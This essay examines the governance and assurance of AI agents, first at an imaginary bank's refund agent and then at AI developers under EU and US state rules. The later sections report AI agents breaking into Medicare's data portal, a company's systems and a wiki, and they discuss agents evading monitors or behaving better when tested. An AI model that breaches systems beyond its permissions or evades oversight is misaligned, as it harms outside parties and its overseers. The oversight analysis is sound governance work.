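The bank should put this division in writing. In a January 2026 filing on its standards for large banks, the OCC describes a formal risk governance framework that includes delegations of authority from the board to management committees and executives. If the delegation lets the head of retail banking raise the refund limit to $300 and no further, staff will know whether a $500 limit needs board approval. The standards, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), also cover what a bank does when someone breaches a risk limit.

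Many directors feel poorly prepared for these decisions. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025) surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries. About two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda. These figures are only a rough guide because respondents rated their own boards and Deloitte sells advice to boards.

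A director can ask how many disputes an error rate is based on without knowing how a language model works. The OCC's *Director's Book*, a guide for bank directors, lists seeking explanations and exercising independent judgment among their individual responsibilities.

### Whether AI needs its own risk appetite

The American and Singaporean supervisors appear to disagree about risk appetite. The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, while MAS expects a clear one, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*.

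But a clear appetite does not have to be a separate one. The MindForge handbook, as Linklaters summarises it, recommends integrating AI-specific risks into a firm's existing risk framework and risk appetite. The imaginary bank could therefore satisfy both supervisors by adding a line about agents to each of three existing statements:

- **Operational losses:** the limits of 1% and $42,000 on wrong refunds.
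- **Compliance:** the agent wrongly refuses no more than 0.5% of disputes from any group of customers.
- **Privacy:** the agent never reads the records of a customer who has not filed the dispute.

A limit of zero is sensible only for events that software can prevent, such as access to the wrong records. If the board set a limit of zero for wrong refunds, the agent would breach it every month, and staff would learn to ignore the limit.

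The best argument for a risk appetite specific to AI is that the loss limits for individual agents add up. A board that allowed each of 40 agents to lose $42,000 a quarter would accept up to $1.68 million in quarterly losses, perhaps without noticing. If all 40 used the same supplier's model, one bad update could cause most of those losses at once. The board could therefore set one combined limit for all agents that share a model.

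### A one-page report on the refund agent

The OCC's framework for examiners suggests what internal reports may contain. Morrison Foerster lists material uses, accountable owners, significant changes, control exceptions, incidents, remediation for customers, concentrations and assurance results. A report on the refund agent's first quarter could fit on one page:

| Item | January to March | Threshold | Status |
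|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use and tier | Refunds on card purchases, up to $200 per dispute without approval; high tier | No unapproved change | Green |
| Volume | 60,000 disputes; 45,000 refunds worth $2.7 million | 75,000 disputes | Green |
| Wrong refunds | 2 in a random sample of 300, or 0.7%; 95% upper limit 2.1% | 1% | Green |
| Limit breaches | None in the complete list of refunds | None | Green |
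| Reviewer overrides | 96 of 4,800 cases, or 2%; last quarter 6% | At least 4% | Amber |
| Overdue findings | One, 44 days late: nobody compares wrong refusals between groups of customers | None more than 30 days late | Red |
| Changes | New model version on 3 February, tested and approved | None untested | Green |
| Incidents | Refund limit off for 19 hours in March; the daily test found the fault | No failure of an absolute limit | Red |
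| Second line's opinion | Refund limit effective with one exception; error rate not shown to be within 1% | Effective, without exceptions | Amber |

The rows on breaches and incidents have to appear together. Directors given only the breaches row would have seen a green status for a control that was off for 19 hours.

Overrides may have fallen because the new model version makes fewer mistakes, or because the reviewers have stopped reading the files. The bank expects about one in ten of these cases to be wrong, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. Operational risk can test this by adding cases with known errors to the queue.

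A threshold on overrides can also change reviewers' decisions. If their manager has to explain any override rate below 4%, they may reject a few sound refunds at the end of the quarter to reach it. The manager should therefore use the results of the test with known errors to explain a low rate, and nobody's bonus should depend on the number of overrides.

The card department can supply the volume figures, but operational risk should write its own opinion. The department may add a reply underneath. If the department could edit the opinion before the board saw it, directors would not know whether "effective with one exception" had originally been "not effective".

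### When green means too few cases

The green status for wrong refunds is the most misleading entry on the page. The reporting software coloured it green because the observed rate of 0.7% is below the 1% threshold. But two errors in 300 cases are consistent with a true rate as high as 2.1%, by the same kind of calculation the testers use for a clean sample. At the observed rate, the bank would have made about 400 wrong refunds in the quarter and lost $28,000 after recoveries. At 2.1%, it would have made about 1,250 and lost $87,500, which exceeds the board's limit of $42,000.

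Under this rule, an agent gets a green status if a sample of 300 contains three errors or fewer. An agent with a true error rate of 1.5% would get a green status about 34% of the time, and one with a rate of 2%, twice what the board allows, would get it about 15% of the time.

The change of model version weakens the evidence further. The new version handled disputes for 57 of the quarter's 90 days, so only about 190 of the 300 cases came from it. If both errors were among those 190, the current agent's observed error rate is 1.1%, which is above the threshold, and the upper limit is about 3.3%. The quarterly average is lower because it includes a version the bank no longer runs.

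A better rule would show green only when the upper limit is within the threshold, and red only when the lower limit is above it. Anything in between, including the refund agent, would be grey, for "not shown".

With 300 cases a quarter, the result would be green only if the sample contained no errors, and even a sound agent usually makes at least one. Directors would therefore see grey in most quarters and rightly conclude that the bank was testing too little. With 3,000 cases, a sound agent would usually be green. The 2,700 extra reviews would take 270 hours a quarter and cost about $10,800, since the bank pays $4 for each six-minute review. The board can decide whether the better information is worth that much.

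Directors who oversee fifty agents cannot study fifty error ranges, and colours save them time. A reasonable compromise is to keep the colours, apply the stricter rule, and print the number of cases beside each colour.

### The wording of an assurance opinion

An opinion should be specific enough that a director can tell what it leaves out. The second line's opinion on the refund limit could read as follows:

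> From 1 January to 31 March, the refund limit operated effectively, except for 19 hours on 11 and 12 March. The limit is meant to keep total refunds on one dispute to no more than $200 unless staff approve the excess. Operational risk read the specification, ran 90 daily tests and checked a complete list of 45,000 refunds. It has high confidence in this conclusion. It did not assess whether the agent paid the right customers.

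| Part | In this opinion | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The refund limit only | The agent also makes good decisions |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March | The limit works today |
| Criteria | $200 per dispute without approval | Any limit at all would have passed |
| Evidence | The specification, 90 tests and a complete list | The testers did more than ask the card department |
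| Exceptions | 19 hours in March | The limit never failed |
| Confidence | High | Every opinion in the report is equally firm |

The opinion on wrong refunds would be much weaker. Operational risk could say that it found two errors in 300 cases and that this is too little evidence to conclude that the error rate is within 1%. It should not call the control ineffective either, because the true rate may well be 0.5%.

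Under the international standard ISAE 3000, accountants word their conclusions according to how much assurance their work supports. For "reasonable assurance", they give a positive conclusion, for example that the controls were effective in all material respects. For "limited assurance", which takes less work, they say only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise. A bank's second line does not have to follow this standard, but it should keep the two kinds of statement apart, because a busy director may read them as the same.

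"No failures found" can be true even when the control hasn't been properly tested. Perhaps nobody looked, or the agent never proposed a refund that the limit should have stopped. The testers may also have checked the wrong thing, for example by trying single payments of $201 but never two payments of $180.

They may also have run too few tests. If a faulty checkpoint lets through one forbidden refund in twenty, ten independent tests will all pass about 60% of the time. A tester who sees ten passes therefore has little basis for calling the checkpoint effective.

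The second line can call a control effective only if it has evidence of both the control's design and its operation, from tests that would probably have revealed a serious failure. The control need not be perfect. For example, an evidence check that misses one in five wrong refunds can be effective if the board accepted that rate in advance and the testers have measured it.

### What internal audit checks for itself

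The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, updated in 2024, organises the subject around governance, management and internal audit, in line with the institute's three lines model. The IIA's general standards, in effect since January 2025, let the head of internal audit rely on other people's assurance work, but the head must document the reasons and remains responsible for the conclusions. The auditors therefore cannot simply pass on the operational risk team's opinion of the refund agent.

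According to American Banker's commentary on the April guidance, Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but neither was designed to challenge management. WorldCom is a more complicated example, because its internal auditors uncovered the accounting fraud in 2002, after the finance chief had asked their head, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the work. Cooper went to the chair of the audit committee instead. The auditors at the imaginary bank also need to be able to go directly to the board if the head of retail banking asks them to wait.

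**Testing independence.** The auditors should look for decisions that the second line changed. If operational risk approved all 40 of the card department's proposals last year, operational risk may have been too compliant, or the department may have withdrawn weak proposals after an early conversation. Emails and drafts would show which happened. The auditors should also compare when the testers set each pass mark with when they received the results. If the pass mark rose from two permitted errors to four the day after the testers found four, the auditors should ask for a strong justification.

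**Re-performing a sample.** The testers judged 298 of the 300 sampled disputes correct. An auditor could draw 60 of those 298 at random and decide each one before looking at the testers' answers. If the auditor finds one wrong refund among the 60, the testers probably missed about five among the 298. The sample would then contain about seven errors instead of two, raising the estimated error rate from 0.7% to 2.3%. One error is weak evidence for this correction, but it is a good reason to reread all 298.

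**Tracing records to their source.** The auditors need to trace records in both directions. They can follow the 45,000 refunds in the board's report back to the payment system, and the two errors back to customers' letters, to check whether the reported figures are real. They can also start from customers' complaints or the card network's records and look for the matching entries in the agent's log. This may reveal disputes that never reached the report, which the auditors would miss if they only worked backwards from it.

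**Checking the inventory.** Suppose the bank's inventory lists 80 agents. The auditors make their own list from digital keys and supplier invoices and find 50 agents, 40 of which are in the inventory. The inventory therefore contains 80% of the agents that the auditors found independently. If it contains 80% of all agents, the bank has about 100:

80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 agents, so about ten are probably on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that being on one list does not make an agent more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because a browser extension that works through an employee's login may have neither a key nor an invoice, and may also have gone unreported. The number of agents missing from both lists could therefore be higher than ten.

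The auditors should also check whether the ten agents they found missing from the inventory can do any damage. If all ten only summarise meetings, the omission is a clerical problem, but if even one can make payments, the board's quarterly reports have left out an agent it needed to know about.

### Escalation and the Medicare breach

A quarterly report is too slow for a serious incident, so the bank also needs rules on whom to notify and how soon. An incident in Australia showed this need in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

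Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

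| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
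| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Even so, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

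The longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. An escalation rule could not have shortened it, because OpenAI did not notice the breach until a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Detection was apparently slow in another case too. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed its agent's attack on the technology firm Hugging Face only well after the threat was over.

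OpenAI's failure to tell the victim during the next 29 days is harder to excuse, because it had a record of the incident. In another case, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki site only after Reuters revealed it.

A short message in August, marked as unconfirmed, would have let Services Australia's staff start validating the vulnerability four weeks earlier. A company has some reason to investigate before it raises an alarm, since a false warning wastes other people's time, but Services Australia confirmed this vulnerability within about a day of starting.

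Legal deadlines do not always prevent such delays, because they start at different moments. US rules give a bank 36 hours to notify its regulator after it *determines* that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred, so a bank that is slow to reach that conclusion gains time. DORA requires a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and also within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The second deadline removes most of the benefit of classifying slowly. The bank's own rules should likewise start from the first credible suspicion:

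| Event | Within an hour | When the board hears |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong refund | Nobody outside the card department, which corrects and records it | In the quarterly total |
| The refund limit fails but no excess leaves the bank | The duty manager suspends payments and tells the head of card disputes and operational risk | The chair of the risk committee hears the next working day |
| The agent reads other customers' records or enters another company's system | The duty manager suspends the agent and tells the chief risk officer, lawyers and cyber security staff | The chair hears the same day |

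In the last case, the bank should also warn the other company within a day, even if it is still investigating. It should telephone someone who can act, then follow up in writing. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours because it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

The bank could equally be the one receiving the warning. Suppose a merchant notices on a Friday evening that the refund agent is paying $200 on every dispute and writes to the bank's public security address. If nobody reads the message until Monday morning, the agent could keep overpaying all weekend. Internal audit can test for this by sending a realistic warning to that address at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, the time OpenAI's email arrived, and measuring how long it takes to reach someone with authority to suspend the agent.

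## The same arrangements at AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI models also run agents internally, as OpenAI was doing when one of its agents broke into the Medicare portal. These agents can write software, run experiments and help train the next model. A developer therefore faces the same questions as the imaginary bank about what its agents may do and who checks them, but until recently no supervisor required it to answer them.

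### Schuett's three lines for AI companies

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, suggested how AI companies could adopt the three lines. He found no sign of them in the public documents of big technology companies or AI research labs. In one survey he cites, 96% of financial institutions in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had adopted them.

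Suppose a developer has an internal agent that can change the software that trains new models. In Schuett's first line, the research lead in charge of the project would manage the agent's risks, under a single executive such as the chief scientific officer. In the second line, risk, legal and compliance staff would advise the research lead and challenge the work, and a chief risk officer would be accountable for the process. In the third line, internal auditors would assess both groups and report to the board's audit committee. The auditors could also hire outsiders to attack the agent and find out whether the first two lines had missed anything.

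Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to a company's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. This advice is hard to follow because the technical safety team may include most of the people who could tell whether the agent is evading a monitor, and a risk department without them might have few useful questions to ask. The developer could instead split the team, so that the researchers who build a monitor never test it.

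Schuett expects the three lines to reduce three kinds of failure:

- **Gaps in coverage.** Two teams may each assume that the other is watching the agent's access to the internet.
- **Measures that work only on paper.** A monitor may read every command the agent gives but miss a harmful one that the agent has split into several steps.
- **A board that knows only what executives tell it.** Internal auditors give directors a second source of information.

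The evidence for these benefits is thin. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk and calls the argument theoretical. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but the survey did not measure risk itself. Results from other industries may also not apply to AI companies, because these companies concentrate on research and their technology has a much wider range of uses than most products.

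Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, including how much technical information auditors need and how often they should audit. For example, outside auditors are more independent, but each one who sees a developer's unreleased work is another person who could leak it.

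### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The EU has since written a similar division into the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires all such providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Most leading developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

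| Responsibility in the Code | Who holds it | Closest role in the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The board |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
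| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assessors where appropriate | Third line |

The Code sets out four responsibilities because it counts the board's own, so it does not add the kind of line that Arndorfer and Minto proposed. Its most useful rule is that the executive for support and monitoring must not also run the work that creates the risk. An auditor can check this in minutes by asking whom the head of risk assessment reports to.

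The Code is looser than a bank's arrangements in two ways. It mentions internal auditors only "if available", so a company without any can still sign. It also lets the executive responsible for support and monitoring conduct the risk assessments. At the imaginary bank, the card department proposes the refund agent's risk tier and the operational risk function challenges it. If a developer's risk officers write the assessment, only the people responsible for assurance are left to challenge it.

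### What three US states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, recur almost word for word in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws place their main duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

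These laws concern catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

| Evidence | California | New York | Illinois | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | The public |
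| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | The public |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | A state agency, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | A state agency; in Illinois also the attorney general |
| Employees' anonymous safety concerns | Yes | No | Yes | Officers and directors, every quarter |
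| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions |

The summaries of internal use matter most for agents inside the firm. A developer's framework must also cover this use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The incident reports cover much less. A breach like the one at Medicare would probably not count as an incident, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. An agent that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if its behaviour also shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

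**California** relies on developers to report their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The anonymous channel for employees makes whistleblowing easier, and a director who reads the concerns each quarter may learn something that executives left out.

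**New York** places its new AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Developers pay the office's costs, and it can write rules that require further reports, but the RAISE Act does not give it a general power to inspect a developer's records. The office is also small, and got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

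**Illinois** goes further. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended. This is the distinction between design and operating effectiveness. The auditor must have experience with specialists in model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority.

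The audit has weaknesses as assurance. The developer writes most of the framework that the auditor checks, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a developer that set a threshold too high could still pass by following it. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, which protects secrets but makes it hard for a second auditor to re-perform the work.

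The third weakness is that the Act guarantees the full report only to the developer. The public and the state receive a redacted copy within 30 days, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details even when state officials ask for access. The Act does not require the developer to give the report to its directors, although a sensible board would ask for it.

In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Later violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. A published finding that a developer ignored its own framework could do more damage, because customers would read it. The imaginary bank, for example, could add the audit report to its file on the refund agent's supplier, though the report would not show whether the model interprets dispute letters correctly.

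A developer does not need to prepare separate documents for each law. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research group that tests AI models, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53. It covers who is responsible for risk, what resources they get and how to promote a healthy risk culture.

### What developers have published

Anthropic has published an unusually large amount about its own arrangements. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised much like an assurance case, with numbered claims about whether the company's models could cause serious harm, an argument for each claim and a list of limitations. It also describes a review before the company uses a new model internally, and the monitoring that follows. Some checks block an agent's action, like a bank's preventive controls, and others examine records afterwards, like its detective controls.

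In one section of the report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment. Claude may notice a gap in the argument that people missed, but it is the least independent reviewer available because it may share the weaknesses of the models being assessed.

The standard that auditors would apply changes quickly. Three versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). An auditor reviewing that year would have to establish which version applied on each date. The company publishes a marked-up comparison with each version, which makes this much easier. It also has a policy for staff who want to report that it is not following the framework.

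Anthropic also publishes safety goals with deadlines. In February it committed to building an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A public goal with a date is easier to check than a general promise, but Anthropic set this goal, built the system and compared it with the bounty results itself. A bank would want someone outside the team that built the system to repeat the comparison.

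Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust for oversight, whose trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint a majority of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with the trust's commentary on the company's assessment of its own progress. Like Schuett's board, the trustees can oversee executives only if somebody independent tells them what is happening inside the company.

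Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews risks and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee can examine those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group resembles a second line without a veto, whereas the imaginary bank's chief risk officer can block a launch. Google DeepMind likewise named internal councils in its February 2025 framework that might review its response when a model approaches a dangerous capability.

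A board's formal powers may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors may have been wrong to dismiss him, but later boards know that directors who try to remove a chief executive can lose their own seats.

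Anthropic has had listed shares since November 2026, and US law requires companies with listed shares to have an audit committee on the board. The committee's legal duties centre on the accounts. It could extend its work to the permissions of internal agents, but the accounting rules would not require this.

### How a developer differs from a bank

| | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Examiners read records, interview staff and can order changes | US state offices mostly receive reports; the EU can demand documents and evaluate models |
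| Standards | Shared methods for validating models and measuring losses | Each company largely writes its own framework |
| Separation | Risk staff work outside the business and may have a veto | People who build models often help to design the tests |
| Harm | Mostly reaches the bank and its customers | Can reach people with no connection to the firm |

The EU comes closest to having a standing supervisor for AI developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the providers. But bank supervisors have learned to recognize weak controls through decades of routine examinations, and the Commission has no comparable experience.

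Financial and AI supervisors could share some tools. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would help officials notice when several developers report similar incidents, but it would not let them inspect anything.

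### Whether bank-style assurance transfers

The argument for using the same arrangements at AI developers is that many of their failures are ordinary failures of control. For example, a bank's auditor would recognise OpenAI's delays after the Medicare breach as a problem without knowing how a language model works. The agent that changes training software needs much the same controls as the refund agent, including its own account, narrow permissions, logs it cannot edit and a tested off switch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats audit practices from other high-stakes industries as a starting point for developers.

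Critics can reply that a bank's methods depend on frequent, small and measurable losses. By the testers' formula, a developer would need about three million clean runs to show that its agent does something harmful in fewer than one run in a million. Large developers have that many runs, but they may not recognise the harmful ones. If a monitor detects only half of the harmful runs, the developer needs six million clean runs. And if the agent behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, no number of test runs is enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

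Expected loss is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected annual loss of $100,000, close to the refund agent's residual loss of $84,000, but few people would treat the two risks alike. The bank can also check its figure against thousands of refunds, while the developer has no such history. If the true chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $10 million, and a year without a catastrophe would give the developer little evidence of which estimate was right.

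The strongest objection to using these arrangements at AI developers is that a developer's directors accept a small chance of catastrophe on behalf of people who have no vote in the company and may never have heard of it. When the imaginary bank's directors accept $42,000 of wrong refunds a quarter, the bank itself bears the loss. Internal audit can tell a developer's directors whether the company is within the limit they set, but it cannot make that limit acceptable to everyone else.

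Bank failures can also hurt people outside the bank, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis, so the contrast with AI developers is imperfect. Governments set minimum capital requirements and send examiners to check that banks meet them, rather than leaving that risk to banks' own boards. The comparison with banks supports outside limits on developers as well as better internal audit.

These arrangements currently work much better for the controls around a developer's agents than for the final judgement about its models. After three months of tests, an auditor could reasonably sign a statement that an agent had no permission to switch off its own monitoring, but would have no accepted test for whether the agent would have done so if it could.
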